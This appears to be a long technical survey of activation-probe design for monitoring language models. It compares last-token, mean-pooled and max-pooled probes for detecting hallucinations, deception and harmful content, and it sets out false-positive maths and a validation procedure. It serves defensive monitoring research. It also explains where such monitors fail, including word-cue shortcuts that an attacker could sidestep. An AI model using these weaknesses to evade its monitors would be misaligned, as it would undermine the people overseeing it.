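Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, compared probes on the last prompt token with probes on the last answer token. The questions were in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two, and each came with a passage containing the answer. On the English questions, moving the probe from the prompt to the answer raised AUROC from 0.77 to 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.76 to 0.89 for Mistral-7B and from 0.77 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-7B. It also raised AUROC in Hindi and Hinglish for all three models, by 0.015 to 0.084. When Singh trained the probes on English and tested them on Hinglish, AUROC was 0.92 to 0.94 at the answer and 0.88 to 0.92 at the prompt.

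The English results deserve the most weight. AUROCs on Hindi and Hinglish were higher, between 0.89 and 0.99, but the models answered so few of those questions correctly that the estimates are unreliable. Mistral answered only 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions correctly. Singh counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a single reference answer, so some correct answers with different wording were probably marked wrong. The Hinglish text is also artificial, made by a program that replaced some Hindi words with English ones. The models were told to give only a short, direct answer, which puts the last token on or near the exact answer. The good results for the last token here therefore don't contradict its weaker results on longer replies.

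Mrykhin and Malykh report what looks like the opposite result, but the two probes they compared differed in more than position. On three sizes of Qwen3 and three datasets, their probe at the end of the prompt beat an ordinary linear probe at the second-last token of the finished answer in eight of nine cases. For the end-of-prompt probe, the researchers also trained a few extra input vectors together with the probe and inserted them into the text before running the model, which changed the activations themselves. When they did the same for the finished answer, AUROC on TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B rose from 0.76 to 0.86. The added vectors can make a forecast from the prompt much stronger, but the comparison is not evidence that the end of the prompt is the better place to read.

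Training the extra vectors takes a lot of compute. It took about 85 minutes on one high-end GPU for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and about 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on arithmetic problems, whereas a linear probe trains on stored activations. Using the vectors should also require a separate run of the model for each text, because the answer comes from the unmodified model.

A system can use a forecast to send a question to a stronger model or trigger a document search before the user sees anything. It can use a check to flag a finished answer, ask for another attempt or choose among several drafts. It is better to train a forecasting probe on the model's error rate over several sampled answers than on the result of one attempt, which depends partly on chance. A probe that checks answers needs a separate label for each one.

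### How single-token probes fail

Some replies have no exact answer. A summary or a piece of advice doesn't depend on one name or number, and a reply that rejects the question may not contain an answer at all. One example in Luo and colleagues' extraction prompt asks which Swedish actress won an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*. The reply claims that none did, so the expected output is "NO ANSWER". The reply is wrong, because Ingrid Bergman won it, but the evaluation would drop it. Orgad and colleagues also dropped replies without a valid answer span, so both teams' scores leave out a type of error that real users will encounter. A builder can detect this problem by counting the replies that have no span. Those replies need a fallback position, such as the last word, and separately reported error rates.

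A reply with several claims is harder to judge from a single token. "It is Columbia, which houses the state university" makes two claims, and a probe at "Columbia" cannot detect an error in the second. Sorting the missed errors by whether the false claim comes before or after the token the probe reads would reveal this failure. The last token can attend to both claims, but a probe there gives one score, which doesn't show which claim caused it. Mrykhin and Malykh acknowledge that their method judges whole answers, while many long replies need a verdict on each claim. All the comparisons above come from question answering, so they don't show how well a last-token probe works on long factual answers or high-stakes conversations.

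The final token may be only a full stop or an end marker. A large change in AUROC when the probe moves back by one token is a sign of this. For the Mistral base model, that step raised AUROC from 0.65 to 0.84 on Winobias, from 0.51 to 0.66 on a similar pronoun test and from 0.85 to 0.95 on film reviews. The tokens responsible can't be identified from the scores, so a builder who sees such a jump should print the tokens. If some replies end in a full stop, some in an end marker and some in a word, part of the variation between activations also reflects the type of token rather than truth. Removing end markers and closing punctuation in both training and use makes the position consistent.

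When truncation is a problem, a last-token probe does well on replies that finished and badly on those that hit the length limit. Truncation can also inflate the probe's score if the model tends to ramble when it is wrong, because the probe can then score well by detecting that the text was cut off. A classifier that uses only the reply's length and whether it finished will show how much of the AUROC could come from this. Probing the last token of the first sentence instead avoids most of the problem, provided that the sentence contains the answer.

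Using another model to find the answer gives up much of the compute a probe saves, especially if each reply can take up to five calls, as in the procedure of Orgad and colleagues. Extraction also delays the probe's result, which may change whenever someone updates the extractor. The model that wrote the reply can extract the answer instead. In a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, each of the four models extracted a short answer from 95 to 99% of its own replies. This avoids running a second model but still requires extra generation. Orgad and colleagues suggest training a small system for the task, which would probably suit a busy service better.

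### Choosing a position on validation data

The best position depends on the model, the task and the length of the replies, so the choice needs to be tested on data from the intended use.

1. Decide whether the probe should forecast errors or check answers.
2. Generate replies with the same model, template, sampling settings and length limit as in use. For a few hundred questions, sample about ten answers each. Divide the data by question, so that answers to one question never appear in both the training and validation sets.
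3. Mark the candidate positions in each reply: the last token of the question, the last template token before the reply, the last exact answer token, the end of the first sentence, the last word and the final token. Print the selected tokens for 50 replies and read them, since errors in locating tokens are common and easy to see.
4. Train a probe for every position and layer, and choose the layer separately for each position. In Qwen3-32B, the median best layer was 53 of 64 at the end of the prompt and 57 near the end of the answer, according to Mrykhin and Malykh.
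5. Compare all positions on the same replies. Keep the replies without an exact answer and score them at the fallback position. Resample the questions to get a confidence interval for each difference in AUROC, and include token probabilities and reply length as baselines.
6. Calculate AUROC separately for sampled answers to the same question, for finished and truncated replies, and for replies with one claim and with several. A position with a good average can fail completely in one of these groups.
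7. Choose the cheapest position that is not clearly worse than the best. A lead of 0.02 for the exact answer token rarely justifies a second model, but a lead of 0.15 may.
8. Measure the chosen probe once on questions that played no part in the selection. Six positions and 32 layers make 192 probes, and the best of 192 validation scores is probably too high.

The result applies only to tasks like those in the validation data. When Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, the probes rarely did better than token probabilities, except between tasks that needed similar skills. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe on two of their three datasets, tested it on the third, and got an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.57. Developers of a service that handles both trivia and arithmetic should therefore run the comparison on each, and may end up with a different position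 and probe for each.

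## Averaging over the response

Mean pooling removes the need to choose a token, so a builder can also use it on replies that have no exact answer or make several claims. It requires no second model to extract the answer and no rule for finding the end of a sentence, and the way the reply ends matters less.

### What averaging gains

A token's score depends on the word, its position and the punctuation around it, as well as on the property the probe should detect. Averaging cancels much of this noise. If each score contains independent noise with standard deviation σ, the noise in a mean over n tokens has standard deviation σ/√n. With σ = 2, averaging 100 tokens reduces it to 0.2. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so their noise is not independent and the actual reduction is smaller.

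Averaging should help most with properties that run through the whole text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares the last token with the mean on sentiment in Yelp reviews and on the truth of short answers, refitting the direction on averaged activations. In three models, averaging raised AUROC by 0.006 to 0.015 on sentiment and lowered it by 0.007 to 0.016 on truthfulness. After correction for multiple comparisons, two of the three losses were significant and none of the gains were. The last token already scored above 0.95 in every case, so the choice made little difference on texts this short.

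Averaging also works on longer answers that draw on retrieved documents. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes to detect claims that the documents do not support. A second model, the reader, processes the documents, the question and the finished answer, and a linear probe takes the reader's average activation over the answer's tokens in one middle layer. Trained on 15,090 annotated answers, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on answers from six models. Asking the reader models directly whether an answer contained unsupported claims gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728.

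Rathmayr and colleagues exclude the documents and the question from the average, because supported and unsupported answers to the same question share those tokens and their activations. If 1,000 such tokens were averaged with a 100-token answer, the answer would make up one eleventh of the average.

### How averaging dilutes a short signal

Suppose k of the n tokens in a reply score s, and the rest score b. Here b is the background score, not the probe's bias. The mean is

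(k·s + (n − k)·b)/n = b + (k/n)(s − b)

For fixed s and b, the mean depends only on the signal's share of the reply, k/n. With s = 4, b = −1 and k = 20, the mean is −1 + 100/n, which is above zero only when the reply is shorter than 100 tokens. A 50-token reply scores 1, but a 200-token reply with the same 20 signal tokens scores −0.5.

Lowering the threshold helps only up to a point. The signal raises the mean by (k/n)(s − b), which shrinks as 1/n when k is fixed, while the noise in the mean, σ/√n, shrinks more slowly. Their ratio, k(s − b)/(σ√n), is the number of standard deviations between a reply with the signal and a typical reply without it. The table assumes σ = 2 and independent noise.

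| Reply length | Mean with 20 signal tokens | Separation with 20 signal tokens | Separation if 20% of tokens carry the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | −0.9 | 1.6 | 15.8 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.5 | 50 |

A longer reply therefore helps when the property is spread throughout it, but not when the property is confined to one passage, where the extra length makes detection harder. At 10,000 tokens, no threshold can reliably separate replies with a 20-token signal from those without one.

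Averaging may dilute the signal less in real replies than the formula suggests, because attention can carry the signal into later tokens and raise their scores too. Rathmayr and colleagues counted an answer as unsupported if any part of it was, and averaging still worked well. They did better still by combining their best probe with the highest token score from a detector trained to mark unsupported passages. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the probe and 0.864 for the detector. This is consistent with the average missing some short errors, but the detector is a separate model and may have helped for other reasons. Taking the maximum also beat averaging on factual errors in all twelve pairs of model and dataset in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), and Kramár and colleagues use a maximum on long inputs partly to prevent dilution.

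### When the background score changes

The formula treats b as a constant, but b can differ between formats and topics. A probe trained on conversational prose may give higher scores to ordinary tokens in code, legal text or bulleted lists. Unlike dilution, which disappears when the reply is short enough, this background shift affects replies of any length.

Averaging over more tokens can increase false positives when harmless text has a background score above the threshold. Suppose harmless code has a background score of 0.2 and the threshold is 0. With normally distributed noise of σ = 2 per token, the monitor flags about 69% of harmless 25-token code replies and 99.9% of those with 1,000 tokens, because the longer average is usually closer to 0.2. AUROC on a test set of ordinary prose would not reveal this problem.

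The evidence that probes depend on format in this way is indirect. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Noël wrapped identical task texts in 36 combinations of wording and computed a direction from averaged activations for each. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for directions from different wordings. Using the last token instead of the mean gave 0.35 for different wordings, so the framing words' influence was not merely due to their number. The study compared directions and did not measure b, but it shows how strongly the surrounding text can shape a probe.

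Small decisions about how to average also affected the results. Noël implemented the same published description in 12 ways, since it did not specify whether to drop the start marker and whitespace tokens before averaging, whether to cut long prompts or how to encode line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation in the results, more than any other single factor. A token mask should therefore specify them.

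One remedy is to train on several formats. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that deception probes trained only on neutral text learned shortcuts that failed under trivial changes of style, and that adding four styles to the training data produced probes that worked on unseen styles. Another remedy is to subtract the bias that the context adds to the score. *Telling FIBS* (2026) adds the reply "Yes." to one copy of a context and "No." to another, then takes the difference between the probe's scores, which cancels any bias the context adds to both. Its simpler probes read a single token, but the same subtraction applies to a mean over tokens.

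An easier option is to measure the average score b of harmless replies in each format and subtract it. This requires the monitor to detect the format, and it doesn't undo dilution. If k of a reply's n tokens score s on average and the rest average b, subtracting b from the reply's mean score leaves only (k/n)(s − b), even when b is known exactly.

### Does the average represent a reply better?

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, tested averaging without training a classifier. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia and asked it to imagine each scene. For each caption, the model wrote 128 tokens, and the team pooled the tokens' final-layer activations into one vector. DINOv2, a vision model, produced a vector for each caption's image.

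The test is whether captions have similar vectors when their images do. For every pair of captions i and j, the team computed the similarity K_ij = u_i · u_j between the two text vectors and L_ij = v_i · v_j between the two image vectors. After centring both tables of similarities, they measured how well the tables agree:

alignment = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩⟨L, L⟩)

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A value of 1 means the tables have the same pattern, and unrelated tables score around 0. The team used a version that corrects the measure's tendency to overstate agreement in small samples.

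| Pooling of the generated tokens | Alignment with the images |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.411 |
| Feature-wise maximum | 0.351 |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.293 |
| Best single position | 0.291 |

The team also averaged the first, middle and final thirds of each text separately. Mixtures of the three vectors aligned better than any one of them, which suggests that different parts of the text carry different information. Results were similar on mathematics and science questions, where the reference vectors came from written solutions. The advantage of averaging disappeared when the team shuffled the captions and images, so smoothing did not cause it.

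Averaging over the prompt tokens, by contrast, reached only 0.184, no better than single tokens near the end of the prompt. Early prompt tokens cannot attend to the rest of the caption, so including them adds little. These results support averaging over the response but not the prompt.

The results are only weak evidence about truthfulness probes, because alignment is higher when a vector captures what a text is about. A correct and an incorrect description of the same power station should have similar vectors, but a truthfulness probe has to separate them. The difference may lie along a single direction that hardly affects overall similarity. Even on the mathematics questions, alignment with the written solutions does not measure whether the model's own answer was right, and the team notes that alignment doesn't establish the correctness of any particular text.

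The single-token comparison also used the same position for every caption, so it doesn't test exact answer tokens, whose position varies. The attention weights were not trained for a classification task either. The experiment does support the claim that averages retain a lot of a reply's content. That is useful if the property depends on content, but it also makes topic a likely source of background shift.

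In a test relevant to probes that read another model's text, Qwen3-14B read text by OLMo3-7B, and averaging more tokens improved alignment at first and then reduced it. Rathmayr and colleagues got good results with averaging in this setting, so it can still work, but a builder should test it with the reader model they plan to use.

### Word content at layer 0

A probe on an average can also score well by detecting which words are present. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) give a clear example in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They built arithmetic problems with several steps and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. Some replacements were off by one, while others were ten times too large or used the wrong unit. They then used linear probes to detect the wrong result from either the last token of the prompt or an average over the whole prompt, which included the earlier step.

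The mean and the last token performed about equally well at their best layers. On Qwen2.5-3B, the mean reached an AUROC of 0.986 and the last token 0.991. But at layer 0, the last token scored 0.500 while the mean scored about 0.91.

Goel and colleagues define layer 0 as the embedding layer, where the model has only looked up a fixed vector for each token. No attention step has taken place, so the model cannot have compared the wrong result with the calculation. If e_v is the vector for vocabulary entry v, and f_v is the share of the prompt's tokens that are v, the average is Σ f_v e_v. Apart from the bias, a linear probe's score is therefore

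w · (Σ f_v e_v) = Σ f_v (w · e_v)

Each vocabulary entry has a fixed weight, and the score depends only on how often the entries occur. Word order has no effect, because the Qwen and Llama models in the experiment add position information only during attention. An AUROC of 0.91 therefore means that clean and corrupted prompts contain noticeably different tokens. For example, multiplying a result by ten adds a zero, and a unit error can replace "minutes" with "hours". Goel and colleagues acknowledge that digits, units, magnitude and length correlate with the label in their data.

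They attribute the high score to the mean including tokens after the error, by which point the network has already processed it. That cannot be true of an embedding layer, which embeds each token separately. Their supporting plots of the running average come from the best layer for mean pooling, not from layer 0. The last token's score of exactly 0.500 also suggests that layer 0 was the embedding layer, because if every prompt ends in the same token, the last-token embeddings are identical and every comparison is a tie.

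Goel and colleagues prefer the last token because it measures what the model has computed by a specific point in the text. It also shows a sharp rise of about 0.39 AUROC between layer 0 and layer 1, which is not visible with the mean because its score is already so high at layer 0. This is a good reason to use the last token for studying how information moves through the model, but its score can still reflect word cues. After one layer, the last token scores about 0.89, close to what word frequencies alone achieve at layer 0. One would expect this if the first attention step simply copied information about the words to the final position, although the scores can't prove that it did.

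The later layers probably add some information. When the team trained probes on four types of error and tested them on the fifth, AUROC stayed above 0.91 for every type and model. Running the same test at layer 0 would show how much of that transfer comes from shared word cues.

### Using a layer-0 baseline

The builder can check for word cues by training a second probe on averaged layer-0 activations, with the same token mask, labels and data splits. The gap between the two probes' AUROCs shows how much the later layers add beyond word frequencies. This baseline is useful even for a last-token probe, whose own layer-0 AUROC may be 0.5 only because every text ends in the same token.

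*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) used this check on questions about company accounts. A probe on the average over the generated tokens detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79. The layer-0 baseline reached about 0.62 to 0.67, so roughly half of the probe's margin above chance was available from the tokens alone. In a smaller trial, a probe on a copy of the model with random weights reached 0.625. Given these baselines, an AUROC of 0.65 would be almost no evidence about what the model has worked out, even though it is modestly above chance.

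Averaged embeddings ignore word order, so the check can miss cues that consist of phrases. A text classifier that counts short word sequences can detect some of these. A more demanding test uses examples with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) ran such a test on probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading cues, the probes classified 60% correctly on all three of the paper's measures, compared with 36 to 39% for classifiers based on words, word sequences or sentence embeddings.

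A surface cue can still be useful to a monitor. If wrong results in real traffic often have an extra zero or an odd unit, flagging them helps the user whether or not the model internally represents the mistake. But the cue has to remain predictive in deployment. Goel and colleagues generated their errors with a program, and a model's own mistakes may look different. Wang's probes lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC when trained on one set of financial questions and tested on another, even though both sets came from company filings. Word cues are even riskier for harmful intent, because an attacker can choose different words.

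The layer-0 baseline and a text classifier should therefore also run on labelled examples from real use. If the probe does no better than the text classifier on those examples, the text classifier is the better monitor, because it needs less compute and no access to activations.

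## Taking the highest score, with or without smoothing

Taking the highest token score avoids the dilution that affects a mean, but a single stray high score can trigger a false alarm. This is more likely in longer responses because they have more tokens. Smoothing the scores before taking the maximum reduces this problem but may miss very short signals.

### Four rules

Suppose a probe gives the n tokens of a response the scores s_1, …, s_n. Four rules build on the highest scores:

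- Maximum: the highest of the n scores.
- Top-k average: the average of the k highest scores, wherever they occur.
- Maximum of a rolling mean: the highest value of (s_i + … + s_{i+m−1})/m, where m is the width of the window and i is its first token.
- Maximum of an exponential moving average: the highest value of e_t, where e_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·e_{t−1} and α is a constant between 0 and 1.

McKenzie and colleagues include the plain maximum, the rolling version and a softer maximum among their probes. The softer maximum is an average that gives more weight to higher-scoring tokens.

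In the exponential moving average, a score from j tokens ago has weight α(1 − α)^j, so its influence fades gradually, whereas a rolling mean drops it all at once. A monitor needs to store only the previous average instead of the last m scores. The average score of harmless text is a sensible starting value e_0, because starting from the first token's own score would give that token full weight, and a stray spike there would not be smoothed.

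A single high-scoring token enters an exponential moving average with weight α and a rolling mean of width m with weight 1/m. In the ten-token example, a rolling mean of width 3 gave the harmful response A a score of 2 and the harmless response B a score of −0.33. An exponential moving average with α = 1/3, starting from −2, gives 1.10 and −0.33, so both responses are again classified correctly at a threshold of 0. With α = 1/2, the scores are 2.06 and 0.5, and the single high-scoring token in B causes a false alarm.

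The top-3 average also gives 2 and −0.33, but the high scores don't have to be adjacent. If the 4 and the 3 in response A were in different sentences, each surrounded by scores of −2, the top-3 average would still be 2, while the best rolling mean would be 0. This helps when evidence is scattered over a response, but in a long harmless response, three stray high scores thousands of words apart can raise the average.

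The number k can be fixed or can grow with the response. HaMI, the detector of factual errors from *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, scores each token with a small neural network. As configured in later experiments, it averages the top 10% of scores, which is two tokens in a 20-token answer and 100 in a 1,000-token one. A passage of 20 high-scoring tokens therefore supplies only a fifth of the scores averaged in the longer answer, so some dilution returns. During generation, a top-k average with fixed k cannot fall once k tokens have arrived, but an average of the top 10% can fall as low-scoring tokens accumulate, so an alarm may have to be withdrawn. The same top-k rules can also select tokens for training, as discussed under per-token training below.

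### Why longer responses cause more false alarms

Suppose each token of a harmless response crosses the threshold with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one token stays below it is 1 − p, and the chance that all n do is (1 − p)^n. A monitor that uses the maximum therefore flags the response with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

When n·p is small, the false positive rate is roughly n·p, so doubling the length doubles it. The table shows the rate for p = 0.0001, then the p that would keep the rate at 1%. The last column gives the threshold needed for that p if harmless scores are normally distributed.

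| Response length | False positive rate at p = 0.0001 | p needed for a 1% rate | Threshold above the average harmless score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 0.00005 | 3.9 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.00001 | 4.3 standard deviations |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.000001 | 4.8 standard deviations |

A threshold that works on 200-token replies would flag most harmless responses of 10,000 tokens. The last column shows that a response 50 times as long needs a threshold only 0.9 standard deviations higher. But this assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, in which extreme scores are very rare. If tokens such as rare names or fragments of code produce extreme scores more often than that, the threshold has to rise much further.

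Neighbouring scores are also correlated, so high scores tend to cluster. If scores stayed the same for ten tokens at a time, a 10,000-token response would have only 1,000 independent chances to cross the threshold, and the rate would be 10% instead of 63%.

Differences between texts can matter even more. Suppose 99% of harmless texts never produce a high score, while in the other 1%, perhaps because they discuss weapons policy, each token crosses the threshold with probability 0.01. The average p is still 0.0001, but the monitor flags 0.9% of 200-token responses and 1% of 10,000-token ones, because length has no effect on texts that cannot trigger it. The formula gives the direction of the effect, so a builder has to measure its size on real traffic, grouped by length. The discussion of thresholds includes measured rates for inputs of up to a million tokens.

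Length can also distort AUROC. If the harmful examples in a test set are longer than the harmless ones, their maximum scores will tend to be higher even if the probe detects nothing. If the harmless examples are longer, a good probe will look worse than it is. Cutting all examples to the same length and repeating the test shows how much of the AUROC comes from length, as long as the cut doesn't remove the harmful passage.

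Averaging the top 10% of scores mostly avoids the growth in false positives, because the typical value of those scores stays about the same as a response gets longer. Unlike the maximum, however, this average can dilute a few high scores in a long response with many lower ones.

### Choosing the window

A rolling mean reduces the effect of stray spikes, because a one-token spike that is x above the background raises the mean of an m-token window by only x/m. It also reduces ordinary noise. But a window wider than the signal averages it with background tokens, which dilutes it, though less than averaging over the whole text would.

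The table applies the earlier mean-pooling example to a response of 10,000 tokens to show how large these effects can be. Signal tokens score 4 on average, background tokens score −1, and the noise is independent and normally distributed with σ = 2. The table gives the amount by which the signal raises the mean of the best-placed window, in standard deviations of that mean. For a 1% false positive rate, a window has to reach about 4.8 standard deviations, since nearly 10,000 windows could cause a false alarm. This threshold is slightly stricter than necessary because overlapping windows share tokens.

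| Window width | 3-token signal | 20-token signal | 100-token signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain maximum) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

A signal stands out most when the window is as wide as the signal. A 20-token window would almost always detect the 20-token signal. The plain maximum would detect it only about 22% of the time, even though each of the 20 tokens is a separate chance to cross the threshold. A mean over the whole response would detect it about 3% of the time. Even the best window width would detect the three-token signal only about a third of the time, and a 20-token window would almost never detect it.

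The builder should set the width of the smoothing window from the shortest passage the monitor has to catch. Finding that length requires looking at where high scores occur in real positive examples. If harmful passages range from one line to several paragraphs, the monitor can run two or three widths at once. Each width needs its own threshold, and their combined false positives have to stay within the limit that would apply to a single width.

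A window doesn't help against a long run of high scores in harmless text, such as a quoted threat. If every token of a 40-token quotation scores high, a 20-token window will flag it as reliably as it would a real threat.

### Feature-wise max pooling

The rules above give each token one score and then combine the scores. Feature-wise max pooling combines tokens earlier. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, use it to detect factual errors, in three steps:

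1. A small network turns each token's activation into 256 learned features. It sets negative values to zero.
2. For each feature, the detector takes the highest value that any token in the response reaches.
3. A linear layer and a sigmoid turn the 256 maxima into one score.

One feature may have its maximum at a date and another at a surname three sentences later, so the detector can combine evidence from different tokens, and no single token determines its output. A builder can look up which token supplied each feature's maximum, but the detector doesn't produce a score for each token that could be displayed over the text or smoothed with a window.

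With feature-wise max pooling, each feature's maximum can only rise as the response gets longer, but the total score can rise or fall because some features have negative weights. The formula for false positives therefore doesn't apply directly, and an alarm raised during generation may have to be withdrawn if the score later falls.

Kramár and colleagues use a related design, MultiMax, in their probes for Gemini. A small network transforms each activation, and then several heads, each with its own learned weights, score every token. When the probe is in use, each head keeps only its highest-scoring token. Different heads can select different tokens, as different features can in Fujikawa and Sato's detector.

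With only one feature, the method is close to ordinary max pooling over token scores. On trivia questions, Fujikawa and Sato found that increasing the number of features from one to 256 raised AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.92 to 0.94 for Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.69 to 0.94 for Llama-3.3-70B. A single feature that sets negative values to zero can get stuck at zero during training, so the 0.69 may understate what a well-trained token probe could do. Even so, good results with 256 features are not evidence that taking the maximum of one linear score will work as well.

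### Results on factual errors

Fujikawa and Sato tested the method on four sets of short questions: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and BioASQ, which covers biomedicine. The models answered in one sentence, without a supporting passage, and their answers averaged 6 to 35 tokens. GPT-5 mini compared each answer with a reference answer and labelled it as hallucinated or factual. The detectors were trained on one answer per question and tested on five per question.

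The team also used LongFact, a set of prompts for detailed factual answers. They asked for about 180 words with a limit of 256 tokens, then for about 750 words with a limit of 1,024. The table gives AUROCs, and those in the first three rows are averages over the four question sets. The mean and the feature-wise maximum use the same network, number of features and tuning budget. The last-token probe follows Orgad and colleagues, and the top-10% average comes from HaMI.

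| Data and model | Last token | Top 10% of token scores | Mean | Feature-wise max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, Llama 8B | 0.824 | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.866 |
| Short answers, Mistral 12B | 0.849 | 0.870 | 0.882 | 0.897 |
| Short answers, Llama 70B | 0.889 | 0.876 | 0.879 | 0.900 |
| LongFact 256, Llama 8B | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.768 | 0.781 |
| LongFact 256, Mistral 12B | 0.619 | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.750 |
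| LongFact 256, Llama 70B | 0.655 | 0.730 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| LongFact 1,024, Llama 8B | 0.748 | 0.818 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| LongFact 1,024, Mistral 12B | 0.669 | 0.716 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| LongFact 1,024, Llama 70B | 0.720 | 0.783 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

On short answers, the feature-wise maximum beat the mean by 0.007 to 0.027 across the twelve pairs of model and dataset. The differences were consistent across five training runs, but those runs used the same questions, so they don't show how much the result would change with new ones. Speed isn't a reason to prefer either rule, since both scored thousands of answers per second on one GPU once the activations were available.

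Whether max pooling beat the mean depended on whether the network was applied before or after pooling. When the team took the maximum of each raw activation dimension and then applied the network, max pooling did worse than the mean in nine of the twelve pairs. Applying the network before taking the maximum raised max pooling's AUROC by 0.007 to 0.057, while the same change moved the mean's AUROC by at most 0.002. A likely reason is that the raw maximum draws its thousands of dimensions from many different tokens, so the network receives a vector that no longer keeps each token's values together. Storing only one raw maximum per response saves space, but it prevents a builder from applying the network before the maximum, which worked better.

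These results don't support high-score rules in general, because the mean-pooled detector beat HaMI's top-10% average in 11 of the 12 short-answer pairs. That detector ends in a linear layer, so it gives the same result as scoring each token with the network and averaging the scores. HaMI's training settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pooling rule. A second version of HaMI, which also measures whether several sampled answers agree, averaged 0.877, 0.889 and 0.885 on the three models. It did better than the feature-wise maximum on the smallest model and worse on the other two, and it requires generating extra answers.

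The differences are largest on LongFact. On Mistral with a 1,024-token limit, the feature-wise maximum scored 0.849, the mean 0.728 and the last-token probe 0.669. Dilution would produce this result, but on Llama 8B the maximum led the mean by only 0.010 at the same limit. Llama 8B's answers were shorter, averaging 391 tokens compared with Mistral's 922. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, though, because Llama 70B's answers averaged 983 tokens and the maximum led the mean by only 0.046.

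The labels are a serious weakness. LongFact has no reference answers, so GPT-5 mini labeled each response from its own knowledge. In a separate check on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions, its labels matched human ones on 95.3% of answers, but this doesn't establish that it can find one wrong date in 750 words. Longer answers have more chances to be wrong because they make more claims, yet the hallucination rate in the training data fell from 12% to 7% on Mistral and from 15% to 4% on Llama 70B when the team asked for more text. The different prompts may have led the models to make safer claims, but the judge may also have missed isolated errors. If it mostly flagged responses with many errors, LongFact is a poor test of whether a detector can find a single one.

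The data also had very few examples of one class. At 1,024 tokens, only 69 of Mistral's 986 training responses and 35 of Llama 70B's 981 were labelled as hallucinated. Llama 70B's test set had 75 hallucinated responses, but with five responses per question, these could come from as few as 15 questions. Llama 8B had the opposite imbalance, with 872 of its 956 training responses labelled as hallucinated. The LongFact results are a good reason to try feature-wise max pooling on long answers, but its 0.121 lead over the mean on Mistral may not carry over to other data.

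### The sparse-signal argument

Fujikawa and Sato also give a mathematical reason why max pooling would train better when few tokens carry the signal. They assume that each feature responds to at most s of the T tokens in a response and is exactly zero on the rest, which therefore contribute nothing to training. They also assume that, on the tokens a feature responds to, its value and its contribution to training stay within fixed positive limits.

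The result concerns the gradient, which measures how much the response's score changes when training adjusts the weights. For hallucinated responses, and with the same weights in both detectors,

(squared gradient with max pooling)/(squared gradient with mean pooling) ≥ c·(T/s)²

where c is a constant that depends on the limits. The reasoning is short. If s tokens have the value u and the rest are zero, the maximum is u and the mean is (s/T)·u. The gradient with respect to the feature's weight in the final layer is the pooled value itself, so max pooling makes it T/s times as large, and squaring gives (T/s)². A similar calculation covers the weights of the network that produces the features. With T = 100 and s = 5, the ratio is 400 times the constant.

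A larger gradient means a small training step on one response moves that response's score further in the right direction. This doesn't imply that a detector trained on thousands of responses will learn faster or rank them better, and Fujikawa and Sato do not claim that it does. If every response had the same share of informative tokens, a detector with mean pooling could compensate with larger weights.

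The theorem also assumes that other tokens are exactly zero, which removes the main difficulties of a real monitor. Without background noise, averaging shrinks a signal but doesn't make it harder to detect, and harmless tokens can never produce a high maximum by chance. The theorem therefore supports max pooling for sparse signals during training, but it doesn't address false positives. It also can't explain much of the gain on the shortest answers. Mistral's trivia answers had a median length of four tokens, so averaging has little room to dilute a signal, yet the feature-wise maximum still beat the mean there by 0.012.

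### Financial text: small differences between topics

The study of financial sentences by Hazenoot and colleagues is a useful check because human experts provided the labels and the property was a topic instead of an error. They apply max pooling to raw activations, which usually did worse than mean pooling on factual errors.

The best rule varied by theme, but some margins were tiny. On environmental sentences, the best last-token probe classified 95.1% correctly and max pooling on the same model classified 95.0%, a difference of about two sentences out of 2,000. Max pooling was slightly ahead on two of the other three models, so there is almost no evidence for preferring the last token on this theme. On social themes, max pooling came first on all four models, by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points over the last token and 0.3 to 1.1 over the mean. On governance, the best max-pooled probe was 0.4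 points ahead of the last-token probe on the same model.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than most of these differences. The team placed each sentence in a prompt with a question about the theme, and tried seven wordings for the governance theme. Across these wordings, the last-token probe's accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points and the mean-pooled probe's by 0.6 to 2.4. One likely reason is that the last token is part of the question rather than the sentence. Comparing pooling rules with a single prompt may therefore measure how well that prompt suits the last token.

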